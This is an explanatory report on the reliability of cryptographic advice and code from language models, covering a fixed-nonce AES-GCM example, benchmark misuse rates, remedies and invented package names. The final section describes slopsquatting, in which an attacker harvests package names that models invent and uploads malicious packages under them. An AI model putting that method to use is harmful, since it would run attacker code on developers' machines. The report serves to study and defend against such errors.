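# Confident technical advice from language models that users cannot verify

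## Why running the code does not show whether cryptographic advice is right

People now ask large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which encryption to use, how to set it up, and whether something they already have is safe. Running code is a poor way to check advice about cryptography, which keeps data secret and detects changes to it. Someone who asks for code that sorts a list can look at the list afterwards, but code that encrypts a list produces unreadable output whether the encryption is strong or worthless.

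A cryptographic algorithm is a fixed mathematical procedure, such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), that uses a secret key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable data, the ciphertext. A protocol is a sequence of messages in which two computers use such algorithms together; TLS, which protects web connections, is the best known. A library is ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs so that they don't have to write the algorithm themselves. As *Beyond Rules* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2025) points out, cryptography protects data only if the algorithm is sound, the implementation is accurate, and the application uses it securely. Cryptographic misuse is a failure of the last condition, in which a program uses a sound algorithm or library in a way that removes its protection.

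### AES-GCM with a fixed nonce

Suppose a developer who maintains a small clinic's booking system asks a model how to encrypt the patient records. The model recommends AES-GCM and supplies a few lines of Python that call a reputable library. The choice of algorithm is sound. AES-GCM is a form of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also detects tampering; *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) gives the standard definition. *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* (Preuß Mattsson) describes AES-GCM as the most widely used algorithm of its type in the world.

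To encrypt a record, AES-GCM needs the key, the record and a nonce, which is a value that a program must never use twice with the same encryption key. The nonce need not be secret, and a program can store it next to the ciphertext. Many specifications call it the initialization vector, or IV. Reduced to what matters here, the code looks like this:

```python
cipher = AESGCM(key)
nonce = b"000000000000"
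ciphertext = cipher.encrypt(nonce, record, None)
assert cipher.decrypt(nonce, ciphertext, None) == record
```

The second line sets the nonce to twelve zeros for every patient. The last line is the developer's test, which decrypts what the program has just encrypted and stops with an error if the result differs from the original. The result never differs, so the test passes for every record.

The reason lies in how GCM encrypts. It does not put the record itself through AES. It puts a counter through AES, starting from a value that depends on the nonce, and the output is a random-looking string of bytes, the keystream. GCM then combines the keystream with the record by XOR (written ⊕), an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A second XOR with the same keystream undoes the first. With P for the plaintext, S for the keystream and C for the ciphertext:

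C = P ⊕ S

C ⊕ S = P ⊕ S ⊕ S = P

The second line is the developer's test written as algebra, and it holds for any keystream S. It holds even if S is all zeros, which would leave the record readable, so passing the test is no evidence of secrecy.

Now take two records. The key and the nonce together determine the keystream completely, so if neither changes, both records meet the same S:

C1 ⊕ C2 = (P1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ S) = P1 ⊕ P2

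The keystream has dropped out of the equation, and with it any need for the key. Anyone who copies the database can compute the left-hand side and so obtain the XOR of the two plaintexts. A single byte from each record is enough to show it, in the hexadecimal notation that programmers use for bytes:

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 41 (the letter A) | 42 (the letter B) |
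| Keystream | 5A | 5A |
| Ciphertext | 1B | 18 |

The XOR of the ciphertexts, 1B ⊕ 18, is 03, and so is the XOR of the plaintexts, 41 ⊕ 42. That value alone does not reveal either letter, but a thief who knows that the first letter is A can compute the keystream, 1B ⊕ 41 = 5A, and then the second letter, 18 ⊕ 5A = 42, which is B. Thieves of real databases often know some of the plaintext, since dates and field names follow a pattern. A thief who once booked an appointment at the clinic knows one complete record and can use it to decrypt every other record, up to the length of the known one.

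Repeating a nonce can let an attacker forge messages as well as compromise their secrecy. In *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specification of GCM, Dworkin (2007) warns that an attacker who sees a repeated nonce can probably work out the internal value behind the tamper check and then forge messages that the program accepts as genuine. Dworkin considers keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret, and requires the chance of ever repeating one under a given key to be at most 1 in 2³² (about one in four billion), whereas the clinic's program repeats its nonce on the second record.

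A more careful developer might also alter one byte of a ciphertext and confirm that decryption fails. That test passes too, because the tamper check works normally on any single message. Encrypting the same record twice and comparing the outputs would reveal the flaw, because the outputs are identical under a fixed nonce and different under fresh ones. This test takes one line of code, but only someone who already knows what a nonce is for would think to write it.

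The example is invented, but the mistake is common in real software. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (2026), traced it to two popular libraries, aes-js and pyaes. If a programmer supplies no IV for counter mode (the encrypting half of GCM, without the tamper check), both libraries silently use the same default value every time, and the pyaes documentation presents this as ordinary usage. GitHub estimates that more than 700,000 code repositories depend on aes-js, directly or indirectly, and nearly 23,000 on pyaes. Trail of Bits found many affected programs in which the reuse did little harm, but it mattered in strongMan, a management tool for virtual private networks. strongMan encrypted the private keys in its database using pyaes with the default IV. It also encrypted certificates with the same key and IV, and since much of a certificate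 is predictable, an attacker with a copy of the database could recover the keystream from the certificates and use it to read the private keys. *IV equals zero security*, by Das, Gopal and colleagues, describes a similar default in an older library, PyCrypto, which set a missing IV to zero in another mode of AES.

In these cases a library's interface and its examples misled the programmers. Code from a language model can mislead a developer in the same way, because it comes from a source that looks competent and runs with no sign of trouble. How often models produce such code has to be measured separately.

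### Errors that leave the program working

Ordinary software faults tend to show up in use. The program stops, or the total on an invoice is wrong and a customer complains. A cryptographic fault usually leaves the program doing everything its users want, because the fault concerns what somebody else could do with the data. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) says such software is difficult to test because the bugs "violate a complex invariant, rather than crash the program". An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, such as "no nonce ever repeats under this key", which one run of the program cannot establish.

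A spreadsheet can also be wrong for years without anyone noticing, and some cryptographic mistakes, such as a key of the wrong length, do cause an immediate error. Running the code is still worthwhile because it confirms that the library exists and accepts the call, but it does not show the clinic whether the advice is right.

Even software written by experts can be insecure for years while appearing to work. In 2014 Apple disclosed that one duplicated line in its code for secure connections had made its devices accept invalid certificates, which let an impostor pose as a legitimate website. Genuine websites still worked, and the bug lasted more than a year. A comparable bug in GnuTLS, a free library for the same purpose, lasted more than ten years. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed private keys on hundreds of thousands of servers, was in the OpenSSL library for two years while the library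 passed its tests, as Gill recalls in *Tested to Work, Not Tested to Secure*.

Those faults were inside libraries, which is the less common type. Lazar and colleagues reviewed the entries marked as cryptographic in the CVE database, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, from January 2011 to May 2014, and kept 269. Only 17% were in the cryptographic libraries themselves. The other 83% were in applications, mostly through misuse of those libraries. However, in 79 of the 223 application bugs, the program never encrypted the data at all. Without them, applications still account for 144 of the remaining 190, or about three quarters. Those 144 included 42 programs that failed to check certificates properly, 35 that used a weak cipher and 25 with the secret key written into the code. The database also covers only what somebody found and reported, so a small clinic's booking system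 would probably never appear in it.

These problems predate the use of language models for programming. Masood and Vargas Martin cite earlier research that found at least one misuse in around 90% of applications that used cryptographic libraries, and they note that developers usually put working features and delivery dates first. Developers seldom found out about their mistakes. Most of the risk lies in how an algorithm is used, so it would remain even if a model recommended the right algorithm every time.

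### Wrong, unsuited or overtaken

The advice to use a fixed nonce was wrong when given, whatever the clinic's circumstances, and any competent reviewer would reject it on sight. Two other kinds of failure are harder to recognize because the same reviewer would approve the advice.

Advice can be right in general but unsuited to the user's case. Suppose the model had told the developer to generate a fresh random 96-bit nonce for each record. That is good advice for a clinic. But random nonces can repeat, so Dworkin's specification limits a program that uses them to 2³² encryptions under one key, at which point the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2³³, just inside the permitted margin. The clinic will never reach that limit, but a service that encrypts 10,000 records a second will reach it in five days. After that, the same code still runs without errors but no longer meets the specification.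 Inside a TLS connection, each record has its own number that can serve as a nonce, so reuse is practically impossible. The blog post *towards a safer footgun* contrasts this with the many settings that have no such number. Where a system cannot guarantee unique nonces, for example because it cannot reliably remember a counter, *AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, 2019) suggests considering a variant of the algorithm that tolerates repetition much better. A model cannot reliably give that advice unless it knows the counter is missing, and a user who has never heard of nonces has no reason to mention it.

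Advice can also be right when it is given and become outdated later. DES, the American encryption standard before AES, was once a respectable choice. Lazar and colleagues report that by 2014 anyone could have a DES key cracked within 24 hours for under $100, yet the file-sharing system OpenAFS had still been using it. The 2007 specification for GCM allows short authentication tags (the values behind the tamper check) of 32 or 64 bits for certain voice and video uses, but according to NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), the coming revision will remove every tag shorter than 96 bits. If a developer chose a 64-bit tag on good advice in 2015, the code still runs as it did then, so running it does not show that the standard is changing.

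Correct knowledge at the time of the answer is enough to prevent wrong advice, but to prevent unsuited advice, somebody has to ask about the user's circumstances. Catching advice that has since been overtaken requires someone to review it years later, when the conversation with the model is long over and the developer may have changed jobs.

### Who is in a position to check

The harm a bad answer does also depends on who receives it. A cryptographic engineer reading the clinic's code can see a constant where the nonce should be and replace it. But people who are able to check code may not do so. The team behind strongSwan, a well-known program for private networks, is also responsible for strongMan, and did not notice the fixed IV in it until Trail of Bits reported it.

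The clinic's developer is in a different position. He knows nothing about nonces, but he programs for a living and could learn the rule in an afternoon. He has no reason to do so, because his test passed and nothing in the output suggests that a rule exists. A single sentence from the model about never repeating the nonce would probably make him look it up. For people like him, what the model leaves out can matter as much as what it gets wrong.

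The clinic's owner may ask the same model whether her patients' records are safe, or which app to use for messaging patients, but she could not judge the answer on its merits with any reasonable amount of effort. She has to rely on how the answer sounds, the product's reputation, or the word of someone she trusts.

The specifications assume the first kind of reader. Dworkin states that the security of GCM ultimately depends on the IT professional who configures, deploys and maintains it, and asks that the documentation give this person detailed instructions. That was a reasonable division of labour in 2007, because anyone who wanted to add AES-GCM to a program generally had to open some documentation. The clinic's developer added it by asking a language model a question and never saw the detailed instructions.

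## Errors in cryptographic recommendations and code

Most research on how often language models get cryptography wrong is about code. Researchers give a model programming tasks that need encryption or a related technique, then count the programs that contain a known kind of mistake, such as the clinic's fixed nonce. The published rates range from under 4% to about 90%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from differences in the tasks and in what each team counted as a mistake.

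### GPT-4 and Java in 2023

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 test of GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 48 short Java tasks, each about one security function, such as encrypting data or storing a password. The tasks covered five APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of commands through which a program uses a library or service). Two are part of Java and handle cryptography and TLS connections, and three come from Google and handle sign-in, fingerprint checks and the detection of tampered apps. The prompts did not ask for secure code, because the team wanted to imitate ordinary developers, who often overlook security. They collected 30 answers to each task, 1,440 in all.

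They scored the answers in three steps. First, an answer had to contain a program that Java's compiler accepts, and 1,057 did. Second, the program had to use the right API. In 111 cases it did not, often because GPT-4 chose one that Google had already retired. Third, the team searched the remaining 946 programs for misuse, using an automatic tool called CryptoGuard where it applied and checking by hand, and found at least one misuse in 68.3% of them. About 300 of the 1,440 answers passed all three steps.

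With Java's own cryptography API, 91% of GPT-4's answers were valid programs, and 99% of those used the right API, but 62% of the programs that used the right API used it unsafely. The rate of unsafe use varied by task, from about 3% for generating random numbers to 19% for hashing (computing a short fingerprint of a file or message) and 100% for ordinary encryption with a single secret key.

Java's default settings partly explain that last figure. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a mode, such as GCM, is the rule for applying it to anything longer. If a programmer doesn't specify a mode, Java defaults to ECB, which encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks of plaintext produce identical ciphertext. Most of GPT-4's programs for this task used ECB. An earlier survey had found misuse in 64% of the places where open-source Java projects used the same API, close to GPT-4's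 62%, and Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the model reproduces the habits of the code it learned from. That is plausible, but the similarity between the two percentages is weak evidence for it.

The study graded only the code, not the explanations. In some answers, the code used MD5, a broken hash function, while the explanation recommended SHA-256. Developers who read the explanation got better advice than the study measured, unlike those who only copied the code.

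### Python and Rust in 2026

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 Python tasks, each in three versions. The neutral version calls for production-ready code without mentioning security. The secure version lists requirements, such as authenticated encryption with a fresh random nonce, and known mistakes to avoid. The insecure version includes the kind of bad advice developers really give, such as switching off certificate checks for compatibility. Each model answered all 450 prompts five times, producing 2,250 programs. The table gives the percentage of programs with at least one vulnerability.

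| Model | Insecure prompt | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 84.5 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 81.7 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
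| All models | 76.9 | 74.2 | 71.7 | |

The first four models date from 2025 and the three small open ones from 2023 and 2024. One of the small models comes out best and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worst, so the table should not be read as a ranking of how well the models understand cryptography. The scoring counts flaws in the text of a program without running it, and a longer, more complete program has more places for a flaw. The 58 types of vulnerability also differ greatly in severity. They include a secret key written into the code, a password that stays in memory longer than necessary, and a signature algorithm that would be awkward to replace later. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that an attacker could break 70% of the programs.

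GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored each program several times, and the majority verdict counted. Manolov and colleagues checked 210 of the scored programs by hand and found GPT-4o 85.65% accurate. About 13% of the flaws it reported were false alarms, and it missed about 15% of the real ones. These errors roughly cancel in the total but may not for each model. GPT-4o repeatedly and wrongly flagged functions that offered stronger hash algorithms in addition to the one requested. The paper describes the 210 programs as 9.33% of those judged, but 210 is 9.33% of a single model's 2,250 programs and only 1.3% of all 15,750. The team also warns that an OpenAI model may share blind spots with the OpenAI models it grades. Since the same judge scored everything, the comparisons between prompts are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

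*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) found serious flaws far less often. Its prompts named the algorithm and the library, so the models had fewer decisions to get wrong. The algorithms were AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, another common form of authenticated encryption that needs a unique nonce. The programs were written in Rust, whose compiler is unusually strict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder, all released by mid-2025, each wrote ten programs for every combination of algorithm and prompt style, 240 in total.

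Only 56 of the 240 programs (23.3%) compiled, 41 of 120 for AES-256-GCM and 15 of 120 for ChaCha20-Poly1305. The three models had similar totals of 18, 18 and 20, but none of the ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs from GPT-4o or DeepSeek Coder compiled, while 15 of Gemini's 18 successes used that algorithm. (The paper reports the counts for each pair of model and algorithm out of 60, but its design allows for only 40, so its percentages for the pairs are too low.) A program that does not compile puts nobody's data at risk, because the developer cannot overlook the failure.

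Among the 56 programs that compiled, the team's checking tool flagged 32, or 57%. All 32 stop running when a decryption fails, so an attacker could crash such a service by sending a corrupted message but could not read anything. Only two programs, 3.6% of those that compiled, had a critical flaw, and both came from Gemini. One contained its secret key as a readable English phrase. The other generated a proper random nonce and then used it for two messages. With only two cases, the rate is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 12%. The checking tool had also missed 4 of 18 flaws in a trial on known examples.

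The style of the prompt made a difference to whether the code compiled:

| Prompt style | Programs that compiled, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One-line request | 21 |
| Do's and don'ts with exact function names | 17 |
| List of general requirements | 14 |
| Three security questions to answer before coding | 4 |

Elsayed and colleagues attribute the poor result in the last row to models inventing plausible but non-existent function names after first reasoning in prose. Their evidence is shaky. They class `generate_nonce()` as non-existent, yet they tell the model to call it in their own do's and don'ts, and one of their compiled programs calls it. Some of these errors may have a simpler cause, such as a missing import line. They also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. At that setting a model largely repeats itself, so ten programs from one prompt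 provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Still, the repeated nonce came from this prompt style, just after the model was asked to name the algorithm's most critical security requirement.

### Newer models

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test of progress. The team repeated the 36 tasks from 2023 that use Java's own APIs, with the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 and with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. With no security instructions, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs contained misuse, against 58.5% for Llama. GPT-4's rate for the same two APIs in 2023 works out at about two thirds. The improvement is probably real, because the misuse criteria came from the earlier study, although the instructions around the tasks were not identical. The team had switched off GPT-5.5's ability to reason before answering,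 and users who leave it on may get better code.

No comparable rates were found for models released since mid-2026. The figures here may not apply to those models, and the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 suggests they could be too high. But on standard tasks from a published benchmark, more than a third of GPT-5.5's valid programs were still unsafe.

### The errors and what an attacker gains

The same mistakes recur across languages and models.

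| Error | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete algorithm | Hashing with MD5 or SHA-1, as in some of GPT-4's programs (Mousavi and colleagues) | The attacker can create two different documents with the same hash, so that a signature on one also fits the other. |
| Wrong mode | AES in ECB mode, as in most of GPT-4's programs for encryption with a single key | The attacker can see which blocks of the plaintext are identical, without the key. |
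| Repeated nonce | One random nonce for two messages, in a Rust program from Gemini 2.5 Pro (Elsayed and colleagues) | The attacker learns the XOR of the two plaintexts and may be able to forge messages. |
| Missing authentication | Encryption without a tamper check; failures of authentication were the most common flaw in CIPHER | The attacker can alter encrypted data, and the program accepts the result. |
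| Weak key derivation | A key made from a password with a fixed salt or fewer than 1,000 rounds of hashing | The attacker can test large numbers of passwords cheaply on a copy of the data. |
| Hard-coded key | The line `"ThisIsASecretKey"` in a program that GPT-4 wrote | Anyone with a copy of the program can read the key and decrypt everything encrypted under it. |

Key derivation turns a password into an encryption key. The program hashes the password many times, which makes each guess at the password slow, and mixes in a salt, a random value that gives two people with the same password different keys. If a program uses 100 rounds of hashing where it should use 100,000, each guess takes the attacker a thousandth of the work. With a fixed salt, the attacker can also try each guess against all users at once.

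Researchers disagree about whether some of these count as errors. For example, CBC, an older mode than GCM, mixes each block with the previous one and starts from a random value. It hides the repetitions that ECB reveals, but it has no tamper check. Mousavi and colleagues gave GPT-4 tasks that asked for CBC and checked whether the key or the starting value was predictable, but their list of misuses does not include encryption without a tamper check. Under CIPHER, the same program would count as vulnerable unless it added a separate tamper check. A developer who followed the first standard would have protected the clinic's records from a thief who copies the database, but not from one who can change it.

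### Knowing the facts and applying them

A model can write unsafe code even when it can state the relevant rule. GPT-4, for example, recommended SHA-256 alongside code that used MD5. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and application separately in 17 models released up to mid-2025 and compared the models with human experts.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
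| 135 multiple-choice questions | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% (best individual) |
| 150 attack challenges | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% (average, on 100 of the challenges) |
| 30 proofs | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% (average) |

OpenAI's o3 got only three of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and the weakest model scored 84.4%, so by 2025 models could answer most questions about textbook facts correctly.

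The attack challenges come from hacking competitions. The solver gets the source code of a flawed encryption scheme and its output, and must recover the hidden message. The models could write and run programs, take up to 100 actions and try each challenge three times. They did well when the flaw was well known, such as when a program encrypts one message twice with RSA, a widely used public-key algorithm, and reuses a value that should differ. They struggled when the attack required new mathematics or several dependent steps, and often applied a familiar attack to a problem it did not fit.

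Breaking a flawed scheme is a different skill from writing a sound one, so the 56% figure is only weak direct evidence of how safe generated code is. But both skills require noticing that a general rule applies to the specific code, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

Small arithmetic errors also caused failures. One question asked for a number to be decrypted with RSA. GPT-4.1 started correctly but computed 44² mod 187 (the remainder when 44² is divided by 187) as 65 instead of 66. Its final result matched none of the numerical options, so it chose "none of the above". A user who could not redo the calculation would have seen a tidy derivation and a definite answer.

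### Asking for secure code

CIPHER compares three versions of each task and finds that reminding models of the rules, the simplest remedy if they already know them, has a small effect. Over all seven models, the secure prompts lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 74.2% to 71.7%. GPT-5.1 improved by almost five percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and GPT-5.1 Codex did better with the insecure prompts than with the secure ones.

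Manolov and colleagues report that the secure prompts often removed the flaw they warned against but left or introduced others. A model told to avoid a fixed nonce would generate a random one but still leave out the tamper check. The clinic's developer would therefore have to name every danger in the prompt, but does not know what the dangers are.

Supplying the guidance from external sources works better, at least on the Java tasks. Lu, Spero and colleagues collected official documentation, secure examples and descriptions of common mistakes, and had a search program insert the five most relevant passages into each prompt. With the three search methods that match passages by meaning, misuse in GPT-5.5's valid programs fell by 22.4 to 31.0 percentage points, to between about 6% and 14%. For Llama, it fell by 29.0 to 32.7 points.

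When the search drew only on the descriptions of mistakes, the reviewers found no misuse in 1,016 valid programs from GPT-5.5. However, the descriptions and the marking criteria both came from the 2023 study, so the model had in effect seen how its programs would be marked. CIPHER's secure prompts were also specific, but its judge looked for 58 types of flaw, compared with 13 in the Java study. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from how much of the marking criteria the guidance covered, and outside a benchmark nobody has a complete list of possible flaws to put in the guidance.

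### Steering a model's internal activations

Another remedy, called steering, changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent the model's input and its output so far. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can alter them as it generates text.

To find out which way to steer, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, assembled 48,000 pairs of programs in four programming languages. The programs in each pair do the same job but differ in one cryptographic decision, such as whether to use SHA-256 or SHA-1. The team ran both programs through a model and subtracted the average activations for the flawed one from those for the sound one. The result is a vector that points from the flawed version to the sound one.

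Arrows for the same mistake pointed in similar directions in all four languages. Arrows for different mistakes had much less in common, but they did share a component. The team's method, CrypSteer, extracts this shared direction and adds it to the activations at every step while the model writes new code:

h′ = h + ασv

Here h is the model's activation at one of its layers, v is the shared direction scaled to length 1, σ measures how widely activations normally vary in that model, and α sets the strength. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged. The table compares that with α = 1, with all figures in percent:

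| Model | Secure, unsteered | Secure, steered | Secure and valid, unsteered | Secure and valid, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.08 | 77.08 | 47.52 | 57.18 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.27 | 56.68 | 21.33 | 26.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.17 | 66.97 | 44.83 | 50.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.23 | 69.52 | 50.58 | 52.90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.87 | 68.72 | 55.83 | 60.87 |

Steering raised the share of secure programs by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points, but the share that was both secure and valid, and so usable by a developer, rose by only 2.32 to 9.67 points. In four of the five models, steering made slightly more programs invalid. Doubling the steering strength also left four of the five with fewer usable programs than the normal strength did.

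The experiment shows that the direction is related to security in general. With α = −1, Llama's share of secure programs fell from 62% to 33%. The method also still helped when the team computed the direction without any examples of a given mistake and then tested the model on that mistake. But the models are small, all from 2024, and each program had to get only one decision right. For encryption modes, that meant choosing CBC over ECB, so a program without a tamper check could count as secure. Even after steering, about 40% to 75% of the programs were insecure or invalid. Most users also cannot apply the method themselves. The clinic's developer, for example, would need ChatGPT's provider to alter the model's activations.

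### Direct questions

There is much less evidence about errors in prose recommendations, such as answers to "which algorithm should I use?", than about errors in code. Error rates for code are a poor substitute because code forces a model to settle every detail, including ones the user never mentioned, whereas in conversation it can add a warning or ask what the data is for. On the other hand, a recommendation to use AES-GCM is correct but incomplete if it leaves the developer to discover that a nonce must never be reused with the same key.

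*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement, testing 11 models on the security of small connected devices that an attacker may physically hold. It includes 67 statements that the model must judge true or false, with reasons. One is that wiping a key from memory immediately after use is enough to stop an attacker who reads the memory chips after cutting the power. This is false because memory keeps its contents for a while without power, and longer if the attacker cools it.

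The models' verdicts were correct 88.5% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. Their explanations for the correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the available marks. Explanations lost marks for omissions as well as errors, so this score does not mean that half of them were false. But a missing point may be the one that matters to the user. The subject is also specialised, and models may do better on common questions about encrypting a database, which textbooks and forums have answered many times.

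Judging a finished statement is easier than making a recommendation, because the statement already identifies the issue. A more realistic test would have the user ask for something unwise. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of model advice, includes such an item, in which a confident user has invented a cipher for customer data. To pass, the model must say that cryptanalysts broke this class of cipher centuries ago and recommend an established algorithm, rather than help improve the user's design. One item can't establish an error rate, and we found no study that measures how often current models choose a suitable algorithm when an ordinary user describes a need in plain language.

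## Packages, libraries and tools that models recommend

Developers often let the model choose the cryptographic library too. Anyone can install other people's code with a single command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each item in a registry is called a package. The clinic's developer, for example, would have typed `pip install cryptography` to download and install the package of that name from PyPI.

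A model's recommendation of a package, library or tool can be wrong even if all the code that follows it is right. The recommended software may not exist, may be out of date, or may be sound but unsuited to the job.

### Invented package names

A language model writes a package name the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. It does not look the name up unless it has a search tool. Package names follow conventions, so an invented one can look exactly like a real one. When a model recommends a package that does not exist, researchers call the error package hallucination.

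In an example from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to set up monitoring for a running program. Its code loaded `@opentelemetry/auto` on one line and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` on the next, but only the second package exists. OpenTelemetry is a real project with 170 packages under that prefix, and one of them could easily have been called `auto`.

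Other false names refer to real software. In Python, the name that loads a package can differ from the name that installs it. For example, a program may load `cv2`, but the package is `opencv-python`. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often use such informal names, and that models from different companies repeat them because the companies train on much the same public text. Models also apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. Programs that use the web framework Ember load `@ember/service`, which looks like a separate package but is part of Ember's main one.

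In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested whether models repeat the false package names they generate. They took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%.

When Spracklen and colleagues prevented four models from choosing unlikely words, the rate of false package names rose slightly. For many prompts, then, the false name is probably the model's most likely answer rather than an unlucky random choice. More randomness still increased the errors, and at the highest temperature settings, the open models tested produced more false names than real ones.

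### How often models invent packages

For their main measurement, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models that were available in early 2024 write 576,000 programs in Python and JavaScript. About half of the tasks came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the outputs contained an installation command, so the team also asked each model which packages its program needed, as a user might after an error message, and which packages would suit the original task. They then compared every package name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm.

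Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Counting repeated names only once, there were 205,474 nonexistent names. The rate of nonexistent names averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of the three, at 3.59%.

Churilov put the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026. The table gives the results in percent.

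| Model | False names among all package names | Answers with at least one false name | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in the first column and first in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the tasks. Churilov had set it to its lowest reasoning level to save money.

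Measured by the share of package names they get wrong, the newer models are about as accurate as the commercial models of 2024, and the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, has caught up with the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough, though, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for lists of packages, whereas Churilov took them from installation commands and the lines of code that load packages. The tasks have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their measured error rates too low.

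Extracting package names from code is also error-prone, because correct code can load a package under a different name, such as `cv2`. Churilov's first versions of the study counted many such lines as inventions. After he corrected this and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Some rarer cases probably remain, and they would inflate the rates for Python but hardly affect JavaScript. This may partly explain why all five models did worse in Python, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had found JavaScript worse.

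*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, averaged over eight models, 24.7% of the package names in Python answers did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if the study had not accounted for modules that come with Python and need no package. Qwen-1.5b, one of the smallest models, produced 100,896 package names in the study as a whole, of which 48,330 did not exist.

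Models of that size run on an ordinary computer, and a clinic might prefer one because whatever its staff type stays in the building. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 Python tasks to another local model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and had a program check the packages in its answers. For 86 tasks (28.7%), the answer still failed the check after a second attempt. The failure rate was zero for 20 tasks in data engineering, 5% for 20 in security and system administration, and 73% for the group of prompts most likely to provoke an invented package. Raj and Sahu wrote 105 of the 300 prompts as provocations, so the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. However, one provocation was to ask for the newest and most capable library for a job, which a real user might well do.

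Half of the names that failed the check exist on PyPI, but a second test flagged them for reasons such as having no listed maintainer. Raj and Sahu treat these as low-quality imitations of well-known packages, but 36 of the 90 flags were for a single name, `pil`. Python programs load Pillow, a genuine image library, under the name `PIL`, so many of the programs flagged for this name may have been correct. The name would be dangerous only if a user typed it into an installation command.

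*WildCode Revisited* (2025) tested five newer models on prompts from real chatbot conversations. Of the 403 different Python modules in their answers, 47 (12%) did not exist. This figure counts each module once, however often it occurred, and every module that appeared in hundreds of programs was real. A user who asks for something common will therefore see an invented name less often than the figure suggests.

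### Registering an invented name

An attacker can exploit such errors by asking a model many programming questions, noting which recommended packages do not exist, and uploading a malicious package under one of those names. If a developer later asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI or npm, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov estimates that querying all five models cost him about $1,160, and an attacker would need only a fraction of those answers.

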